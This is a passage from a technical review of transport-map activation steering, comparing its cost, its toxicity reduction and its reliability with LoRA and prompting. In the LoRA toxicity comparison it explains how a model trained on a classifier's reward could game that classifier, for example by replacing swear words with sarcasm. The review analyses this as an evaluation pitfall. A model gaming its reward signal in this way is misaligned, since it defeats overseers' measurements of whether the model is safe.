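As with LinEAS, joint training made a large difference when properties were combined. The lead over prompting should be interpreted with some caution, because the gates learned most behaviours from texts by a larger Qwen model, and another Qwen model judged many of the answers. The experiments don't include transport maps, so they don't show how LinEAS would compare.

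The gates are less good at preserving performance on other tasks. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with jointly trained gates and 41.6% with constant strengths. The loss of almost 7 points is unsurprising, since the gates are trained only on texts that should show the properties, with nothing like the DSAS control set. The gates also don't seem to simply detect what is missing. After joint training on Llama-3.1-8B, the two gates had opposite signs about 61% of the time, so one of them was steering away from its own property.

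### When the classifier is wrong

When a classifier controls the steering strength, inputs it misclassifies are steered too strongly or too weakly. On 600 new comments, half of them toxic, the DSAS classifiers were right 76% to 80% of the time.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 inputs would lead to toxic answers, and applying a map would prevent 80% of those answers. A detector determines whether the map is applied to each input. At one setting, it misses 20% of the 50 toxic cases and falsely flags 20% of the 950 harmless ones. A stricter setting misses 40% and falsely flags 4%.

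| | Steer everything | Miss 20%, falsely flag 20% | Miss 40%, falsely flag 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic cases missed | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Toxic answers despite steering | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Toxic answers in total | 10 | 18 | 26 |
| Harmless inputs steered | 950 | 190 | 38 |

At the first setting, the detector leaves 760 harmless inputs unsteered, but the model gives 8 more toxic answers than it would if every input were steered. Only 40 of the 230 steered inputs needed steering, because harmless inputs are so much more common. A stronger map that prevents 95% of toxic answers on the inputs it steers would reduce the total number of toxic answers from 18 to 12. No map can reduce it below 10, because the detector misses 10 inputs that lead to toxic answers, and these are never steered.

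DSAS softens these errors by scaling the steering with a probability instead of turning it fully on or off. When the classifier is unsure about a token, the token gets some steering whether it is toxic or harmless. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added heavy noise to the training activations, the classifier's output settled around 0.5, and the results approached those of plain CAA at half strength. This is reassuring for cases where the classifier has learned nothing, but not for cases where it is confidently wrong about a particular kind of input.

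How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the steering does. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) describes adding a steering vector to a speech model when a user interrupts it. The model's answers got worse only gradually as the researchers added the vector at wrong moments more often. False alarms probably do more harm when the steering makes a model refuse. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) use a detector to check each prompt once, and if it flags the prompt, they add a refusal direction throughout the answer. A single false alarm can therefore leave the user with no answer. Their steering also protected no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the same detector flagged a prompt.

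A classifier can also be confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data. To guard against this, COBRAS, the method of Dalili and colleagues, separately reduces the steering strength for prompts whose activations are far from its stored examples, and turns steering off if a prompt is further away than every prompt in a reference set. This protects unusual but harmless prompts, but it would also leave a harmful request in an unfamiliar form unsteered.

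## What steering costs in time and memory

A transport map must be fitted, stored and applied to every token the model generates, and each of these takes time or memory. Rodríguez and colleagues call AcT's computational overhead negligible, but they support this mainly by counting operations, and the evidence from measured speeds is more mixed.

### Storing a map

Linear-AcT keeps two numbers, ω and β, for each activation. For the 52 normalisation layers of Gemma2-2B, at four bytes per number, this takes

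2 × 52 × 2,304 × 4 = 958,464 bytes,

a little under a megabyte. Storing the lower and upper limits of the transport support doubles it. The model itself has about 2.6 billion weights, or 5.2 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a thousand maps without support limits would need less than a fifth of the model's own space. Sparse LinEAS maps can be smaller still. A map that changes 1,000 activations needs only their positions and two numbers each, about 12 kilobytes.

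Some of the newer methods need much more memory. At four bytes per number, full matrices for the same 52 layers would take 1.1 gigabytes, and the FLAS network for Gemma-2-2B takes about 390 megabytes. HyperSteer's network has 2.6 billion parameters, about as many as the model it steers. HyperTransport's network for DMD2 needs only 24 megabytes and can replace any number of stored maps.

Storage is a weak reason to prefer steering to LoRA. The LoRA that Rodríguez and colleagues trained on Gemma2-2B for the LinEAS preprint has only 0.8 million parameters, which take up about 3 megabytes.

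### Folding a map into the weights

A map can run at no extra cost if it directly follows a linear layer and its strength is fixed. A linear layer computes y = Wx + d, where W is a matrix of weights and d is a vector of constants called the bias. At strength λ, the map turns y into ω̃ ⊙ y + λβ, with ω̃ = 1 + λ(ω − 1). Substituting the first formula into the second gives

T(Wx + d) = (diag(ω̃)W)x + (ω̃ ⊙ d + λβ).

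This is another linear layer of the same size. To build it, we multiply each row of W by the matching entry of ω̃ and replace the bias. Suppose one output is 2x₁ − x₂ + 3 and its map at the chosen strength is 1.5a + 1. Then the folded layer computes 3x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 5.5 directly.

A map with bounded support can't be folded into the model's weights, because no single matrix can change the values inside a range and leave those outside it unchanged. AcT's toxicity maps use bounded support by default, so they can't be folded as published. Removing the bounds would make them foldable but would raise perplexity.

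Some layers also have no bias to absorb the shift λβ, so the software has to add it separately for every token. The normalisation layers of Gemma2-2B divide a vector by its root mean square and multiply each entry by a learned gain, which can absorb ω̃ but not λβ. The output projections of the attention heads in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 have no bias either. The extra step is awkward for Mean-AcT, which consists only of a shift, while AURA has no shift and avoids the problem. The normalisation layers in SDXL's UNet have a scaling and a shift for every channel, so a style map with unlimited support folds into them completely.

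Maps on the residual stream are harder to fold into the weights. The stream after a block is the block's input plus what the block added, so scaling the stream would mean scaling both, and no single layer produces the input. LoRA avoids these difficulties because its update BA has the same shape as W and can always be added to it.

Folding also gives up some of the flexibility of steering. Changing λ means rewriting the weights, and two users who share a copy of the model can't choose different strengths. A strength that depends on the input, as in DSAS, has to be computed for every token. (The gates in CLAS are an exception in principle. They make the whole change linear in the activations, so it would fold if a linear layer had produced those activations.)

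### Measured speed

If we don't fold the map, applying it takes one multiplication and one addition per activation. For the 119,808 activations in the Gemma2-2B example, this adds about 240,000 operations per token to the roughly 5 billion the model already performs. By this count, steering should slow the model down by less than a hundredth of a percent.

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured a much larger slowdown in their paper *EasySteer*. EasySteer adds steering to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models efficiently. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an A6000 graphics card and added vectors of zeros, so that steering took time but didn't change the length of the answers. The table gives tokens per second for answers of up to 128 tokens (short) and up to 2,048 tokens (long).

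| Steering | One request, short | One request, long | Many requests, short | Many requests, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 60.6 | 58.6 | 9,194 | 7,244 |
| All 28 layers | 53.3 | 56.8 | 8,991 | 7,074 |
| All 28 layers, three vectors | 44.4 | 52.3 | 8,307 | 6,854 |

Steering all layers reduced speed by 21% for a single short request and by 6.5% for many long ones. For the short request, the time per token rose from 14.8 to 16.5 milliseconds with one steered layer and to 18.8 with all 28. The first layer added 1.7 milliseconds and the other 27 added only 2.3 between them, so the extra arithmetic can't explain the slowdown. The time most likely goes into intercepting the activations and starting extra operations on the graphics card, which matters less when many requests share the work.

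Jin and colleagues found almost no slowdown from steering with a fixed vector. On an A100, Gemma-2-2B took 34.1 milliseconds per token without steering and 34.5 with a mean shift at one layer. But their unsteered model was already slower than Xu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model on a weaker GPU, so slow software may have hidden some of the delay from steering.

Neither group timed an affine map. Linear-AcT requires an extra multiplication and acts at 52 places in Gemma2-2B, so unless its maps are folded into the model, it would probably add at least as much time as the all-layer vectors in EasySteer. Combining each map with the preceding normalisation in one custom operation could reduce the added time.

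Methods that compute a new change for every token slow generation more. FLAS, with three steps, raised the time per token by 52% on Gemma-2-2B and 39% on Gemma-2-9B. Jin and colleagues expect better-optimised code to reduce these increases to 25–30% and 18–22%. HyperSteer, by contrast, generated tokens at almost normal speed but took 3.5 times as long as unsteered Gemma-2-2B to process the prompt, because it first had to predict a vector.

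Other adaptive methods also add time before the first token or through extra passes. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a method whose main delay comes from ranking the layers once at the start. *SteerVLM* (2025), which covers steering a model that reads both images and text, attributes most of its method's added time to a second forward pass that records the unsteered activations.

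### Fitting one concept

Nearly all the computation in fitting Linear-AcT goes into running the examples through the model. Sorting two lists of 700 values for each of the 119,808 activations takes about 1.6 billion comparisons, fewer than the operations Gemma2-2B needs for one token.

The computation needed for sequential fitting depends on the implementation. Rodríguez and colleagues count two forward passes per example, one to collect activations and one to apply the new maps. This assumes that the program saves each layer's output and continues from there. If it restarts from the input for every layer, fitting 52 evenly spaced layers takes the equivalent of 26.5 full passes per example.

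Averaging activations over each sentence's tokens keeps the memory needed for fitting manageable. With 1,400 sentences, the averages for all 52 layers take 671 megabytes. Storing the activations for every token would take about 17 gigabytes if the sentences had 25 tokens each. Sequential fitting needs the averages for only one layer at a time, about 13 megabytes.

In the LinEAS preprint, Rodríguez and colleagues give the following times for fitting on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences:

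| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| ITI | 4 seconds |
| Linear-AcT | 16 seconds |
| LinEAS, 1,000 steps | 564 seconds |
| LoRA with reinforcement learning | 5,940 seconds |

LinEAS takes 35 times as long as Linear-AcT because it makes 1,000 forward and backward passes through the model. It also needs more memory because backpropagation stores intermediate results from the forward pass.

The 99 minutes for LoRA mostly reflect the use of reinforcement learning. In this setup, the model repeatedly generated texts, a toxicity classifier scored them, and the training algorithm used the scores to update the LoRA weights. Training a LoRA directly on example texts skips the generation and scoring, so each step would probably take about as long as a LinEAS step. Training by gradient descent can take little compute. Jin and colleagues cite about 666 trillion operations per concept for ReFT-r1, which trains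 a low-rank change to the activations. Gemma-2-2B uses about as many operations to process 130,000 tokens.

These times don't include the search for a good strength, which Linear-AcT avoids if λ = 1 works. Trying another strength doesn't require refitting the map, but it does require generating and judging new text. Generating 1,000 continuations of 50 tokens takes about 6 seconds per strength at the 9,000 tokens per second that EasySteer reached with many short requests. At 30 tokens per second, one continuation at a time, it takes 28 minutes, far longer than fitting the map. Prompting can also require setup. In AxBench, a larger model writes the steering prompt for each concept, and Jin and colleagues point out that measurements of generation speed don't include this step.

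### When a hypernetwork pays off

Fitting takes longer on image generators, even for methods without gradient descent. Maiorca and colleagues report these times per concept:

| Method | DMD2 | Nitro-1-PixArt |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 641 s | 138 s |
| ITI | 1,290 s | 320 s |
| Linear-AcT | 775 s | 167 s |
| LinEAS | 936 s | 543 s |
| HyperTransport, after training | 0.258 s | 0.078 s |

CAA only needs a difference of means, yet fitting it takes more than ten minutes on DMD2. This is probably because Maiorca and colleagues fitted CAA, ITI and Linear-AcT one layer at a time, with the changes to earlier layers already in place. They steered 256 layers in DMD2 and 56 in Nitro-1-PixArt, so Linear-AcT took about 3 seconds per layer on both generators and CAA took about 2.5. Fitting all layers simultaneously should be much faster, and it gave nearly the same results in the toxicity experiments on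 Gemma2-2B.

HyperTransport, which predicts maps from a description, produces a new map 3,600 to 7,000 times faster than LinEAS fits one. But it first has to be trained, which took eight hours on eight H100 graphics cards, or 64 GPU-hours. Maiorca and colleagues put the cost of fitting LinEAS separately to the same 610 training concepts at about 170 GPU-hours. That is 170/610 ≈ 0.28 GPU-hours per concept, so HyperTransport breaks even at

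64 / 0.28 ≈ 230 concepts.

Using the 936 seconds in the table gives a slightly higher figure, 246. The time per new map is too short to affect either result. For 10,000 concepts, HyperTransport would need about 65 GPU-hours in total and LinEAS about 2,800.

The break-even point depends heavily on which method is the alternative. Against Linear-AcT on DMD2, it is about 300 concepts. If training for Nitro-1-PixArt also takes 64 GPU-hours, the break-even point there is about 420 concepts against LinEAS and 1,400 against Linear-AcT. These figures exclude the work of collecting example prompts for hundreds of training concepts. Someone with a fixed set of 250 concepts also couldn't train on only those and expect the network to handle new ones as well as it did after training on 610.

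When a user is waiting, the length of the wait matters more than total computing time. LinEAS takes 15 minutes to fit a new style, which is too long for an image editor that lets people type in any style. Such an editor may need a hypernetwork even if people request only 50 styles. For a small fixed set of styles, fitting each one in advance takes less computing time than training a hypernetwork.

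### Access and serving software

Steering this way requires access to the model's internals. People who use a model only through a company's website or programming interface can't record its activations or install a map unless the company offers this. Anyone who can download the weights can do both, although the fastest software for running models may make this harder.

Researchers usually fit maps with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which makes it easy to read and change activations but is slow. With steering at all layers and many long requests, EasySteer generated 7,074 tokens per second, while two tools built on Transformers generated 653 and 317. The choice of software can therefore affect speed far more than steering itself does.

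vLLM still doesn't let users change activations without an add-on, according to Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*. Their plug-in, developed at IBM, builds steering into vLLM's CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of operations that the graphics card can replay without starting each one separately. They describe the remaining slowdown as small. Each request can have its own vector, layers and strength.

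Another plug-in, *vLLM-Lens*, also supports different steering for each request. vLLM processes tokens from many requests together, so the plug-in has to track which tokens belong to which request. It was about 20% slower than plain vLLM in a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, but the test recorded activations and didn't steer them. The plug-in also ran across four machines on Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, but only to read activations for lie detection.

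The built-in steering in these tools acts on the residual stream or the output of whole blocks. Linear-AcT and LinEAS worked best at the normalisation layers or attention outputs inside the blocks, so using them there would take some extra programming. vLLM Hook can attach custom code to selected parts of a model, but only in a mode that doesn't use CUDA graphs. If a map can be folded completely into existing weights and biases, it needs no plug-in, because the result is an ordinary model that vLLM can load.

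## Transport steering compared with fine-tuning and prompting

Folding a fixed affine map into a linear layer gives an ordinary model with slightly different weights, which fine-tuning could in principle also have produced. Transport steering and fine-tuning differ in which changes they allow and how they find them.

Take a layer that computes Wx + d. Folding in a map with scalings ω adds

ΔW = (diag(ω) − I)W

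to its weights and also changes its bias. For a 2,304 by 2,304 matrix W, just 2,304 scalings determine ΔW. But if none of them is 1, ΔW has the same rank as W, so it can act in up to 2,304 independent directions. A LoRA of rank 2 trains 9,216 numbers for the same matrix, and its update BA acts in at most two. Neither kind of change includes the other. LoRA can add a multiple of one activation to another, which separate maps can't do. Separate maps can double all of the layer's outputs, which a rank-2 LoRA can't do.

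A mean shift changes only the bias and leaves W as it is. Some fine-tuning methods are similarly restricted. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) mention BitFit, which trains a model's biases, and DiffFit, which trains the biases and scales of a diffusion transformer. Linear-AcT has the same kind of parameters as DiffFit, but it computes them from two lists of activations, while DiffFit learns them by gradient descent on the target task.

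Prompting changes a model's activations without new weights or transport maps. The instruction is added as extra tokens, and attention carries information from them to later tokens. The size of the change therefore depends on the text, as it does with steering methods that adapt to their input.

### LoRA, ReFT and a prompt against toxicity

The most direct comparison is in the 2025 preprint on LinEAS. Rodríguez and colleagues tried to make four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters less toxic, using 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. Besides their own maps, they tested three alternatives:

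- a LoRA of rank 2 on the attention layers, trained by reinforcement learning with a toxicity classifier as the reward
- ReFT (representation fine-tuning), which freezes the weights and trains a low-rank change to the activations
- the instruction "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" in front of each prompt.

The first table shows the percentage of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts, followed by the percentage on the harder TET prompts.

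| Method | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.00 / 23.1 | 4.00 / 13.4 | 4.30 / 18.6 | 3.92 / 25.2 |
| LoRA | 1.07 / 7.9 | 0.83 / 3.5 | 1.97 / 5.1 | 1.30 / 6.6 |
| LinEAS | 1.07 / 12.7 | 0.73 / 4.0 | 2.30 / 12.1 | 1.88 / 15.4 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.50 / 13.9 | 1.60 / 7.8 | 2.23 / 11.1 | 2.25 / 16.0 |
| ReFT | 2.57 / 18.2 | 2.85 / 11.2 | 2.25 / 10.4 | 3.33 / 20.4 |
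| Prompting | 4.07 / 21.0 | 4.60 / 12.3 | 4.20 / 15.7 | 6.80 / 21.2 |

The second shows perplexity on Wikipedia, followed by the MMLU score in percent.

| Method | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 13.67 / 61.0 | 14.79 / 53.0 | 8.49 / 48.3 | 10.67 / 74.3 |
| LoRA | 13.70 / 60.8 | 15.38 / 52.6 | 8.67 / 47.8 | 10.68 / 74.1 |
| LinEAS | 14.10 / 60.0 | 15.46 / 52.2 | 8.38 / 48.1 | 10.83 / 73.6 |
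| Linear-AcT | 13.88 / 60.1 | 14.78 / 52.4 | 8.67 / 47.7 | 10.77 / 73.6 |
| ReFT | 15.58 / 58.8 | 19.93 / 49.0 | 51.58 / 35.6 | 13.80 / 70.4 |
| Prompting | 13.65 / 61.0 | 14.81 / 53.2 | 8.51 / 48.2 | 10.65 / 74.2 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, LinEAS tied with LoRA on Qwen-1.5B and did slightly better on Gemma2-2B. LoRA did better on the other two models, though on DeepSeek-7B the gap was smaller than LoRA's variation between runs.

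On TET, LoRA removed more toxicity than LinEAS on all four models, with reductions of 66% to 74% compared with 35% to 70%. LoRA also degraded three of the four models slightly less, as measured by both perplexity and MMLU. In the preprint's abstract, Rodríguez and colleagues describe LinEAS as on par with far more involved fine-tuning approaches, which fits the results on the first set of prompts much better than those on TET. In the NeurIPS abstract, they say only that it becomes competitive with methods that have "access to strong supervision".

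That supervision is the main reason for caution about LoRA's lead, because the classifier that supplied LoRA's reward also counted toxic continuations in the test. LoRA could therefore learn what the classifier flags, including its mistakes. If the classifier misses sarcastic insults, for example, a model could earn a better score by replacing swear words with sarcasm, without becoming less toxic. LinEAS never receives the classifier's scores during training, so it isn't rewarded for exploiting those mistakes. A second judge, like the language model that rated toxicity in the 2024 AcT experiments, would have shown how much of LoRA's lead reflected a real reduction in toxicity.

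The limit of 32 examples also restricts LinEAS more than LoRA. LinEAS learns about toxicity only from these sentences, which are samples from two distributions. LoRA also learns from continuations that the model writes and the classifier scores during training, which provide far more labelled text than the 32 sentences.

ReFT had no such extra supply, and it trained between 0.4 and 1.1 million parameters. Its perplexity on DeepSeek-7B rose to 51.58 with a standard deviation of about 40, so some runs must have gone badly wrong. Overfitting, the obvious explanation, can't be the only one, because with 1,024 examples per set ReFT lowered Qwen-7B's MMLU score further, to 60.4%, and left DeepSeek-7B at 33.2%, with slightly more toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts than without steering. The training set-up may have suited ReFT badly, so these results are weak evidence about the method in general.

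The larger sets helped LoRA most. With 1,024 examples, it removed 79% to 90% of the toxicity on TET, compared with 45% to 74% for LinEAS. For DeepSeek-7B, toxicity on TET fell to 1.95% with LoRA and 9.49% with LinEAS. More examples give LinEAS better estimates of the two distributions, but its maps still only scale and shift each activation, and its loss still compares sentence averages rather than the text the model writes.

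Prompting reduced toxicity on TET by only 8% to 16% and raised it on RealToxicityPrompts for three of the four models. But the prompt was a single fixed sentence, and at least one model, Gemma2-2B, had no instruction training, as in the two-concept test, so the result can't be generalized to chat models.

LoRA and LinEAS differ both in the changes they can make and in the information they learn from, so the tables can't separate the effects of these two differences. Training a LoRA on the 64 sentences alone and training the affine maps with the classifier's reward would have made the comparison cleaner.

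### The same gains from constant vectors

Meral and colleagues started from public image generators that other groups had improved by reinforcement learning, with rewards such as correctly spelled text in a picture or a predicted human preference. In six of the eight cases below, the training had produced a LoRA, and in the other two it had changed all the weights. They asked how much of the improvement would remain if they froze the original weights and only added constant vectors to the output of each block.

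The vectors are the same for every prompt, position and random seed. They differ between blocks, text and image tokens, and early and late denoising steps. They also differ between the two passes that many generators make at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), this gives 188 vectors with 288,768 numbers in total, about 1.5% of the 18.8 million in the LoRA.

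They found the vectors in two ways. The simpler is a mean shift, for which they ran the original and improved models on the same noisy pictures and averaged the difference in each block's output. They did this block by block, with the vectors for earlier blocks in place. This resembles fitting Mean-AcT in sequence, except that the source and target activations come from two models instead of two sets of prompts.

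The other way is to train all the vectors together by gradient descent on

L(s) = E‖v_s − v_RL‖²,

where v_s is the velocity predicted by the original model with the vectors s added, and v_RL is the velocity predicted by the improved model. The velocity is the direction in which the generator moves the noisy picture at that step. The reward doesn't appear in this loss. The table shows what share of the reward gain each kind of vector recovered.

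| Generator | Reward | Averaged vectors | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | correct text in the picture | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | correct objects and composition (GenEval) | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| SD3.5-M | human preference (PickScore) | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore, no penalty for leaving the original model | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1 [dev], all weights | human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
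| Wan2.1 (video) | human preference (HPSv3) | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video), all weights | score computed by rules | 60.8% | 89.8% |

Both columns use vectors of the same form, so their results differ only because of how Meral and colleagues found the vectors. For PickScore on SD3.5-M, the averaged vectors pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short. Scaling them to the length of the trained vectors raised the gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the trained vectors. Tuning the strength λ would have a similar effect on a mean shift.

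For text in pictures, difference-of-means vectors would not have been enough at any strength, because they almost entirely lacked the useful direction. Meral and colleagues removed the component along these vectors from the trained ones, and the remainder kept 96% of the gain.

LinEAS maps placed at the same points could represent solutions like these with every scaling set to 1. Training with the LinEAS loss might not find them, because a map can match the average activations and still miss the change that improves the output. Meral and colleagues did not test any transport maps, so their results don't show how well fitting full distributions, sequentially or jointly, would work.

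They also trained the vectors directly on the reward, starting from zero, with the same reinforcement learning method used for the LoRAs. The vectors reached 104.6% of LoRA's gain for rendering text in images and 103.6% for PickScore. In a user study, people rated images made with the vectors about as highly as those from the LoRA models. LoRA can change a model in many more ways, but this brought no measurable advantage in reward on these two tasks.

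The vectors are constant and contain nothing about the prompt, but they can help a generator spell whatever words a user asks for because the frozen layers combine them with activations that depend on the prompt. Meral and colleagues tested this on SD3.5-M by making the image tokens attend to text tokens from the unsteered model, with everything else unchanged. Most of the gains disappeared, both for the vectors and for the models improved by reinforcement learning. Adding vectors only to the text tokens, during the early steps of the pass with the prompt, recovered 89.5% of the gain in text rendering and 73.7% of the gain in PickScore.

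The same experiments include a rare comparison with prompting for images. Adding one fixed phrase to every prompt produced less than 30% of the vectors' gain. A single trained prompt token, from an earlier study that Meral and colleagues cite, recovered only 7% to 32% of the gains from reinforcement learning.

In this experiment, SD3.5-M ran for 40 denoising steps, and one set of vectors for all 40 worked almost as well as separate sets for early and late steps. This is further evidence that fixed maps can work in multi-step generators, although these vectors came from gradient descent and acted on text tokens as well as image tokens.

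The paper's title is stronger than its experiments support. They show that constant vectors can reproduce most of the average reward, but the weight changes may have other effects that the reward doesn't measure. The velocity-matching method also needs an improved model to copy, so it is more useful for explaining reinforcement learning than for replacing it.

The original model already had these abilities to some degree. Meral and colleagues looked at composition prompts on which SD3.5-M had failed with three random seeds. On these prompts, the model succeeded 14.9% of the time with a fourth seed, and the vectors recovered 97.7% of the improvement. The vectors can therefore make a rare success common, but none of the tests used a task the original model could never do.

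Evidence on language models supports the same conclusion but is more limited. Meral and colleagues cite work by Sinii and colleagues, in which steering vectors trained with a reward for solving mathematics problems matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning. *unsupervised discovery of steering vectors*, a small experiment posted on a forum, trained 20 LoRAs on Qwen1.5-14B to produce new behaviours and tested whether a difference of mean activations could reproduce each one. It reproduced five. This is consistent with the results for averaged vectors on images, since a trained vector might still reproduce a LoRA that a mean difference does not.

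### AxBench and later comparisons

Steering methods have had trouble beating a good prompt. In AxBench (2025), prompting was best at making a chat model write about a given concept, followed by fine-tuning. The steering methods tested, including a mean shift, did worse. Several later methods were attempts to close this gap. HyperSteer and FLAS, for instance, train a network on thousands of concepts. Others train a steering vector on preferences, so that adding the vector promotes a concept and subtracting it suppresses the concept.

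The FLAS experiments of Jin and colleagues tested a transport method, AcT, on this benchmark. AcT was never clearly better than the mean shift, which had already performed clearly worse than prompting, so AcT also compares poorly with prompting.

AxBench is a demanding test for such a map because the text must also follow an unrelated instruction. Linear-AcT would lose points there for drifting from fairy tale to botany, as it does in the "flower" example.

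Steering does better against prompting when it is trained on example answers by gradient descent. Gurgurov and colleagues compared the two on nine chat models, using an overall score similar to AxBench's. For a single language or behaviour, steering with gates that adapt its strength beat prompting on seven models and came within two points on the other two. For combinations of three properties, such as a formal, truthful answer in Polish, jointly trained gates scored at least 80% on every model.

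Simpler steering scored lower than prompting. With two properties, steering at a constant strength averaged 70.6% when the target language was English but only 26.5% when it was Arabic, while prompting scored 73.3% and 69.2%. Two other methods for combining properties, K-Steering and ORBIT, averaged 43.2% and 48.2% across languages, compared with 72.4% for prompting. Gurgurov and colleagues included neither transport maps nor fine-tuning of the weights in these comparisons.

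They also looked at whether steering and prompting change a model in similar ways. They decoded the activations of the last five layers into next-token predictions and measured their divergence from a prompted model's predictions. For a single property, the average divergence was 9.14 without steering, 7.64 with a constant strength and 5.23 with gates. The gated model therefore moved part of the way towards the state that an instruction would have produced, although its input contained no such instruction.

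Apart from the toxicity test, direct comparisons between transport maps and prompting don't clearly favour either approach. LinEAS did about as well as prompting at combining two concepts. HyperTransport produced stronger image styles than prompting but kept less of the content.

### Choosing an approach

LinEAS is a sensible choice for a broad property such as toxicity when there are only a few dozen example sentences and no reliable way to score the model's answers. Linear-AcT is a reasonable first attempt because it fits in seconds. If a good scoring function or a thousand examples are available, the toxicity results favour LoRA, provided the outcome is checked with a different judge. Prompting needs no examples, and for a chat model it should normally come first because it is quick to try and gives a baseline for the other methods to beat.

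The choice of method also depends on the number of behaviours. For one permanent behaviour, a LoRA merged into the weights is convenient because the model then runs on ordinary software. For many behaviours that users switch on one at a time, small stored maps and LoRAs both work. Combining behaviours is harder because the best gates of Gurgurov and colleagues require joint training for each combination, and 20 behaviours form 190 pairs. A prompt can name both behaviours in a pair, so prompting has a large practical advantage when nobody knows in advance which combinations users will want.

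The clearest reason to steer is that the strength is adjustable. *CAUSAL-STEER* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) lists discreteness among the weaknesses of current methods for controlling a text's style, and uses steering to vary properties such as formality continuously. Words like "slightly" in a prompt give only rough control. A LoRA can also be scaled by computing W + sBA, where a small s makes a small change to the weights. But s = 1 only marks where training stopped, whereas λ = 1 applies the full transport map, which is fitted to move activations to the target distribution.

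The most difficult criterion is the complexity of the behaviour. Separate affine maps suit properties that affect most of a text or picture, such as tone or painting style. Replacing a fact takes more than separate maps. *SAKE* reports more robust edits than earlier knowledge-editing methods, but it uses a map that treats activations jointly.

For skills, a rough first check is to run the unsteered model on the task many times. If it sometimes succeeds, constant vectors trained on a reward may be enough, as they were for spelling words in pictures. They would need the same scoring function and kind of training as a LoRA, so they would save parameters but not effort. If the model never succeeds, the evidence gives no reason to expect a transport map to help, and fine-tuning on examples of the skill is the safer choice.

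## How far transport steering can be relied on for safety

A safety control should work on nearly every input that could lead to harm, because reducing harm on average is not enough. It should also leave the model's other behaviour intact, and keep working on prompts written to defeat it and on text unlike the examples it learned from. The toxicity experiments with AcT and LinEAS test only a small part of these requirements.

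### What average toxicity leaves out

The measured benefit depends heavily on how researchers score toxicity. Dalili and colleagues used the Perspective API, which scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Linear-AcT lowered the average score by only 6% to 9% on their four models, for example from 0.218 to 0.199 on Llama3.1-8B. In the original AcT experiments, the share of toxic continuations on Llama3-8B fell by a factor of 4.3.

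Both results can be right, because the share of toxic texts can fall much more than the average toxicity score. Suppose 40 of 1,000 texts score 0.9 for toxicity and the rest score 0.15. If steering leaves only 5 texts at 0.9, the share of toxic texts falls by 88%, but the average score falls only from 0.180 to 0.154, or about 15%. Dalili and colleagues also describe steering at a single layer, whereas AcT usually steers dozens.

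Neither kind of score measures rare, severe outputs well. A share counts a mild insult and a credible threat equally, so steering could remove most of the insults, leave every threat in place and still score well. Detecting rare outputs also takes large samples. If a test of n outputs finds no severe case, the true rate p could still be about 3/n, because the chance of finding none, (1 − p)ⁿ, is still about 5% at that rate. With 1,000 continuations, that is 0.3%, or 3,000 severe outputs per million.

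Toxicity can also fall because the model has stopped working. In the LinEAS preprint, Rodríguez and colleagues applied CAA after every block, using 32 examples per set. MMLU scores fell relative to the unsteered model for Gemma2-2B and at least one other model.

| Model | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity, TET | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.00% → 0.80% | 13.4% → 2.4% | 53.0% → 26.9% |
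| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30% → 0.07% | 18.6% → 0.3% | 48.3% → 23.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00% → 1.15% | 23.1% → 5.8% | 61.0% → 37.7% |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92% → 1.20% | 25.2% → 9.3% | 74.3% → 48.6% |

CAA had the lowest toxicity on TET of any method, including LoRA, for three of the four models. But with CAA, DeepSeek-7B's MMLU score was slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and its perplexity on Wikipedia exceeded 1,000. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore reject these toxicity results, noting that "random sentences are not toxic". Applying CAA only at the middle layer preserved most of the MMLU score but hardly reduced toxicity.

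A collapse this large is easy to notice, but a smaller one may be harder to detect. If steering made one answer in fifty incoherent, toxicity would fall slightly and MMLU, which only tests whether the model picks the right option, might not change. To catch the problem, someone would have to read the outputs or use a judge that scores their coherence separately.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

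In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked at individual inputs instead of averages. They applied CAA to Llama2-7B-chat on 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of an AI assistant. Each question has two answers, one that shows a given behaviour (y⁺) and one that doesn't (y⁻). They measured

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻),

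where the logits are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Steering pushes an input in the intended direction if it raises m.

On average, steering raised m for all seven kinds of training prompt tested, but it lowered m on about a third of the inputs. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. An average can hide these decreases. If steering raises m by 3 on two thirds of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average change is still +1.67.

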